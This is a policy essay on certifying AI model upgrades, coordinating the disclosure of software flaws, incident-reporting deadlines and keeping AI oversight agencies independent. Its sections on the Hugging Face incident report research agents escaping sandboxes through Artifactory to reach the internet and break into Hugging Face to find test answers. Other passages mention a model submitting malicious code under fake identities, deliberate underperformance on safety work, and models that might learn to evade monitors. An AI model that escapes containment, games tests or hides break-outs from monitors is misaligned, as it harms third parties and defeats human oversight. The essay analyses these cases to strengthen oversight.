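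The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change to a frontier model's deployment that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The developer must publish a new report before or at release, but doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

This definition is somewhat circular, because the developer must first know which changes make an assessment necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria. The definition also concerns deployment, so a developer could retrain a model, offer it through the same app with the same features and name, and argue that it was neither new nor substantially modified. Under the criteria, any change to the weights should count as a new version that needs testing, and the test results should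 determine whether the developer must submit a new report.

For very large developers, the government could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. If such a developer's licensed verifier determined that a material change had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would also have to report this within seven days. But a verifier can't assess a change it doesn't know about, so Congress should require developers to send their verifiers a running list of changes, including those the developers consider minor.

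### How behaviour changes between versions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. OpenAI later explained that several changes, including one that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each seemed helpful alone but might have caused the problem together.

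The updated model was still called GPT-4o, so users could not tell from the name that it had changed. An auditor of OpenAI's update process would have found tests, a trial and a way to withdraw the update, and might well have approved it.

A new version can also make an old test result misleading. In peralice's small experiment, a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark barely changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. An auditor who had found that Fable 5.1 ignored such hints, and assumed that Fable 5.2 did too, might have trusted Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on a test that contained one.

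Test results from an earlier version of an AI system can lead auditors to overestimate or underestimate the risks of an upgrade. Suppose one version of a coding agent breaks out of its test environment in 40 per cent of trials and the next version does so in 4 per cent. An auditor using the old result would overestimate the new version's breakout rate tenfold. Underestimating a risk is more dangerous. If the old version worked equally hard on every task but the new one quietly did worse work on safety research, an auditor using the old result would miss the change.

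### Sorting five kinds of upgrade

A certifier can't examine every change closely, so it needs a way to decide which ones need the most work. The table shows one way to do this for the firm whose program reads travel-insurance claims and approves payments of up to £500. The times are rough estimates.

| Change | Tests before release | Who signs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface text | Confirm that the model never reads the text; check the screens | A colleague of the author | Same day |
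| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Repeat a fixed set of claims; try instructions hidden in receipts | The firm's safety manager | 1 to 2 days |
| New tool access | Try to misuse the tool in an isolated copy; check limits and logs | Outside auditor | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Fine-tuning | All earlier tests, plus secret ones; compare groups of claimants; look for triggers in the new data | Safety manager if an approved plan covers it; otherwise the auditor | 3 days, or 2 weeks with the auditor |
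| New base model | Full assessment, reusing evidence only for parts that have not changed | The certifier | 6 to 8 weeks |

The ranking depends on what a change could do, not on how many lines of code it takes. New words on a help page are harmless if only people read them, but if the program also feeds that page to the model, the edit ranks with changes to system prompts. Changing a prompt can do a lot of damage. In July 2025, xAI blamed added instructions, rather than the underlying model, for 16 hours of offensive posts by its Grok chatbot, some of which praised Hitler.

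To test a new prompt, the firm runs the old and new versions on the same claims and compares their mistakes. If the old version wrongly pays 1 per cent of claims and the new one 2 per cent, the firm must run about 2,300 claims through each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A computer can do this overnight if the firm already knows the right decision on each claim.

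The firm would learn little about a new tool from those tests. Suppose the tool lets the program change customers' bank details. The model and its score on old claims could stay the same, but a forged email might now redirect hundreds of payments. An outsider should therefore try to redirect payments this way before the firm turns the tool on.

If the firm switches to a new base model, it can keep its evidence that the £500 limit works, because ordinary code enforces the limit. It should gather nearly all its other evidence again. A frontier developer could sort its changes in much the same way.

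The firm would have an incentive to call a change minor, since that saves weeks. The auditor should re-check a random tenth of the firm's classifications and move doubtful changes to the stricter category. The firm should also test the final combination of changes, because a GPT-4o update went wrong even though the individual changes in it had looked good separately.

### Staged release and rollback

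Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and an update causes a serious error in one of every 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 errors a day, while a release to 1 per cent of conversations would cause about one. At that rate, there is a 14 per cent chance of seeing no errors in the first two days, so the developer should wait about a week before expanding the release.

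Releasing an upgrade to a few users first works best when somebody notices the fault and one failure does limited damage. A model that flatters users can pass a small trial because many of them like it. If a model might escape its developer's control, even a 1 per cent release could cause a disaster, so tests for such dangers have to come before any release.

The developer also needs to be able to restore the previous version. UL's *Software Update Management System*, a testing company's guide to the rules for cars, explains that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails. An AI developer needs this ability even when an update installs correctly, because the new version may behave badly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o everywhere, and in the meantime changed the system prompt to reduce the newer version's flattery. A certifier should require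 companies to practise a rollback and time it.

Rolling back a security repair restores the original flaw, so the developer also needs a safe, limited version of the service to fall back on. For example, the claims program could recommend payments for a person to approve instead of making them itself.

### An emergency route for security repairs

A company should be able to release an urgent security repair immediately. A named manager would confirm that it fixes a specific flaw, adds no features and has passed a short set of tests. The company would notify the certifier within 24 hours, and the certificate would remain valid for 14 days while the auditor ran the remaining tests. If the repair failed those tests or the company missed the deadline, the certificate would cover only the reduced service until the company had fixed the problem.

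The later tests matter because a hurried repair can have side effects. For example, Anthropic's June filter for Fable 5 rejected harmless coding requests more often. Customers can tolerate that for two weeks, but they might switch to a less protected model if it continued.

Companies will be tempted to describe ordinary upgrades as security repairs. An auditor can compare the old and new versions of code, filters and prompts to see whether a feature was added. Nobody can do that reliably with retrained weights, so the emergency route should allow retraining only when no other repair would work. A company that abuses the route should pay a large fine but keep the right to use it, because its customers will still need the next repair quickly.

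## A government security agency that finds flaws and gets them fixed

An emergency route for repairs helps only after somebody has found the flaw and told the maker. Certifiers can't do all of this, because they examine a system at a few set times and people discover new flaws every day. A government security agency could do it continuously. It would search for flaws, receive reports from outsiders, rank the flaws, tell the maker, set a deadline, confirm the repair and warn users. Governments already do parts of this for ordinary software.

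### How a software flaw gets repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

Someone who finds such a flaw starts by checking that it is real, usually by reproducing it on a test machine, and estimating the damage it could do. A flaw that lets a stranger impersonate a bank ranks well above one that crashes a photo viewer. The finder then tells the maker privately and allows some time for a repair before publishing the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives a slow company a reason to act, because attackers can also read the details once they are published.

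The usual deadline has been 90 days, but AI is shortening it. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days if they are severe and 45 days if they are not. A maker can ask for another 14 days if it is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If the maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, a role well suited to a government agency. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

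A government can order some users to install a repair, while a private finder can only threaten to publish the flaw. Since 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a public list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and federal agencies must fix them by set dates. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that CISA listed a flaw in Gitea, a program for storing code, on 25 August 2026 with a deadline of 28 August. The next day it added a flaw in Citrix networking equipment that the vendor had patched on 30 June, and two flaws that were eleven years old. So an agency should keep a case open after the maker releases a patch and find out how many machines still run the old version, which it can often do by scanning the internet.

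The deadlines have been weaker than they look, since agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that requires agencies to fix the riskiest flaws fast and lets them put off the rest. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them, or flaws without a patch. Users most need a warning in those cases, since they can still disconnect a machine or switch off the faulty feature.

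### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them severe. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated severe and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent severe. The model's ratings were therefore somewhat too high, but most of its findings were worth a maintainer's time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75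 of them, or 14 per cent.

Anthropic also keeps a public count of flaws at every severity level. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) lists those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
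| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The true picture is probably a little better than the table suggests. Anthropic can miss a patch that a maintainer releases without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Many reports are also recent. But the waiting list is longer than the table shows, because Anthropic has confirmed other flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

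Companies repair their own code much faster. Businesses using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If a volunteer can repair two flaws a month and receives ten, a shorter deadline just means that the finder publishes the other eight before they are repaired, unless the two agree on a slower pace, as Anthropic says it tries to do. But a slower pace gives criminals with a similar model more time to find the same flaws.

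A government agency should therefore spend much of its money on repairs. If each of the 4,458 flaws took an engineer five days at $1,000 a day, repairing all of them would cost about $22 million. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million for open-source security, but as credits for using Anthropic's models. The credits can help with writing patches, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept each one.

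### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning for flaws, check reports and help distribute fixes. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Companies take part voluntarily. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), reports arrive through a system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures for decades.

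If five companies scan the same library and find the same flaw, a clearinghouse can send the maintainer one checked report instead of five unchecked ones. It can also tell maintainers which flaws foreign spies are likely to want. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thinks this could be valuable, but warns in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants. She adds that no single order of repairs would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. It would make sense for the agency to rank flaws by how easily attackers can use them, and for each user to judge how important the affected machine is.

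The centre may not have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A store of unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target for thieves. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. To reduce the risk of theft, a clearinghouse could similarly hold only a hash and a contact address for most flaws, fetch the details when an analyst needs them, and delete them after the repair.

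Choosing the Treasury to lead is harder to defend. Banks were early users of Mythos, but the Treasury has little experience of coordinating repairs. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argues that Congress gave this job to CISA and that the government should rebuild CISA's staff instead. Whoever runs the clearinghouse should publish how long repairs took before and after it opened, as Moussouris recommends, so that others can tell whether it helped.

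### A flaw with no faulty line

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off. The models ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents exploited Artifactory, a program that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They then used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on its servers.

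The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

The flaws in Artifactory were ordinary software flaws, which OpenAI (2026) reported to the vendor, whose engineers could find and change the faulty code. OpenAI blocked a known route out and rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another. The more serious flaw was the models' tendency to cheat and break into other systems when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI traces this partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating, but engineers cannot find and delete the tendency in a model's weights as they would a faulty line of code.

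Tests can also miss a flaw that a model still has. After the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. If the model attacked in 20 per cent of runs on its own, for example, it would do so in less than 0.2 per cent of runs within ChatGPT. An assessor who ran 100 tests of the public product would probably see no attacks.

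Retraining changes the model itself, which a filter does not, but it may cause new faults. OpenAI is training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken. A model trained this way might also give up on tasks that are merely hard. If the training penalises only the break-outs that monitors notice, the model might instead learn to break out less visibly. Either fault could reduce the number of detected break-outs, which would look like an improvement.

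### What "fixed" can mean for a model

The agency can check a software repair as an auditor would, by repeating the original attack and trying variations, and then confirm that the rest of the program still works. It can test a model the same way, but the results are rates, such as how often the attack succeeds.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a dangerous answer in 30 per cent of attempts, and the developer retrains the model. The original wording now never works, but reworded versions that the agency has kept secret still work 25 per cent of the time, so the flaw is almost unchanged. To show that it has become rare, the agency would need to see thousands of varied, independent attempts fail.

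The agency should run these tests with the filters on and with them off. If the flaw disappears only when the filters are on, the agency should record it as contained, not repaired, and list the uses that depend on the filters. OpenAI's models caused their damage in a setting where the company had left the safeguards off. The agency should then repeat older tests to look for side effects, including refusals of harmless requests, before the repaired version goes through the upgrade rules.

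Some flaws will be impossible to fix. The agency could then have the developer stop offering the model for the dangerous use, for instance by removing its internet access, and close the case as long as someone checks that the restriction stays in place.

Telling the maker and warning users also work differently for models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals', so the agency should alert all the main developers before it publishes anything. The public warning should name the affected versions, the danger and what users can do, but leave out the wording of the attack because anyone could copy it. If the model has public weights, the warning also has to reach the firms that built products on it, because nobody can update their copies for them.

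### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A security agency can act much sooner if companies have to tell it what has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts as one even if nobody is harmed, and so does unauthorised access to its weights.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report in stages. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. For other severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Staging is sensible because in the first day a company usually knows that something is wrong but not why. But the Act covers products on the market, so it would not have applied to the internal research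 model that drove the Hugging Face break-in.

In that incident, when the reporting deadline started would have mattered more than whether it was 24 or 72 hours. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline that started with the July alert would have expired on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public. One that started on 26 May, when an agent first got onto the internet, would have expired on 29 May, six weeks before the break-in.

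OpenAI says that the leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July didn't know what the other team had seen. A law should therefore start the reporting deadline when any employee sees good evidence that a model has escaped its limits, not when senior managers have understood it. It should also state that unapproved internet access counts as loss of control, even during a test. Companies could reasonably complain that models try forbidden shortcuts constantly and that the agency would receive too many reports to handle. Requiring a short first notice for actual escapes and a monthly summary of failed attempts would keep the number manageable.

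The company should also have to warn the victim immediately. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, but a hospital might not have done so.

Reporting deadlines can't help with incidents that nobody notices. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because companies chose to disclose them, and that Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins only months later. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to keep logs and search them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

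The public can also wait a long time for details. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in late October that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake identities to submit malicious code in July, during AISI's hacking test. Officials knew sooner because a government institute ran the test, but other developers could have used the details in August. An agency should send developers a short technical warning within days, even if the full investigation takes months.

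### Protected reports of near misses

Aviation has a good way to learn about mistakes that did no harm. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The FAA had started the scheme a year earlier, but handed the reports to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator.

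AI companies and their employees have similar reasons not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warns that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The July text of the FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public, but doesn't protect employees from being fired for using it.

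A law could bar regulators from fining a company over a near miss that it reported promptly, and bar companies from punishing staff who report one. An engineer who saw the message board in May could then have told the agency directly. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or harm to outsiders, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. It should also end if a company reports the same weakness five times and never fixes it, since the company could otherwise keep reporting the weakness to avoid fines instead of fixing it.

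### Whether an intelligence agency should do the work

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, would bring obvious strengths. It employs some of the best hackers in the country and knows which flaws foreign governments are using. The order creating the clearinghouse requires the Treasury to consult it. The NSA also sometimes reports flaws so that they can be fixed. In January 2020 it publicly told Microsoft about a serious one in Windows that it could have kept secret.

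But the NSA needs unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers. It reportedly kept one Windows flaw secret for about five years. Somebody stole the attack code, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many users hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers around the world, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

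Supporters of keeping some flaws secret can reply that a few of these flaws produce intelligence that prevents wars or terrorist attacks. Officials from several American agencies already meet to weigh that benefit against the danger to the public. AI weakens the case for secrecy. If a rival has a 6 per cent chance each year of finding the same flaw, the chance over three years is 17 per cent. If cheap AI searches raise the yearly chance to 60 per cent, the three-year chance rises to 94 per cent. The agency is then mostly leaving its own country exposed to an attack that others can also carry out.

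The same conflict could arise over AI models. An agency that learned how to make a popular chatbot reveal its users' conversations might want to use that method on a foreign official who relies on the chatbot. A developer that suspected this would be unwise to report such a flaw to the agency.

A civilian agency should therefore receive the reports and manage the repairs, and the law should forbid anyone to delay a repair to let spies keep using a flaw that an outsider reported. The NSA could contribute its own discoveries and warn about attacks in progress. It would need to see some reports to do this, but it should get them only after the maker has received them and the repair deadline has started to run.

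### Repair, investigation and certification

One agency could help developers fix their systems and certify the results. This would save money, and people who had spent months on a model's flaws would understand the model better than a new assessor would. These are serious advantages because so few experts are available.

The agency would be judging its own work. If its engineers helped a developer design a sandbox in April and its inspectors found the sandbox unsafe in June, the inspectors would be admitting that their colleagues had given bad advice. Developers would also hesitate to ask for help if every question might count against them at the next assessment, just as pilots hesitated to write to the FAA.

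The history of American nuclear power shows a stronger form of this conflict. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics came to believe it neglected safety to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so separation does not guarantee good regulation. The comparison is also imperfect, because an agency that fixes flaws is working for safety too, and so has less reason to excuse a dangerous model than an agency whose job is to promote AI.

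Accident investigation is a closer comparison. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. In the same period, Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The board can't write rules or ground aircraft, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the government must respond to the recommendations within 90 days. This arrangement leaves the board free to blame the regulator. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, it criticised how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the way pilots would likely react to several simultaneous alarms.

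No equivalent exists for AI. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and they published their own report, but other companies may not invite outside investigators. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022, which wrote a critical report on a break-in at Microsoft. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, midway through an investigation. An AI board would need to be established by statute and have the power to demand logs, weights and testimony. It could be small, since it would investigate only a few serious incidents a year.

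The certifier should also be separate from the repair agency, though the two can share laboratories and test methods. The agency would have to tell the certifier about any severe flaw that the developer had not repaired by the deadline. Before the deadline, it would share only what the certifier needed to protect the public, and the developer could not lose its certificate solely because of a prompt report.

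The current arrangements don't keep these jobs apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA helps set the secret standard for which models need review and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments, because these centres don't depend on money from developers. One centre it names is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs Gold Eagle's intake of flaws. The institute could do either job well, but the government should not give it both for the same model.
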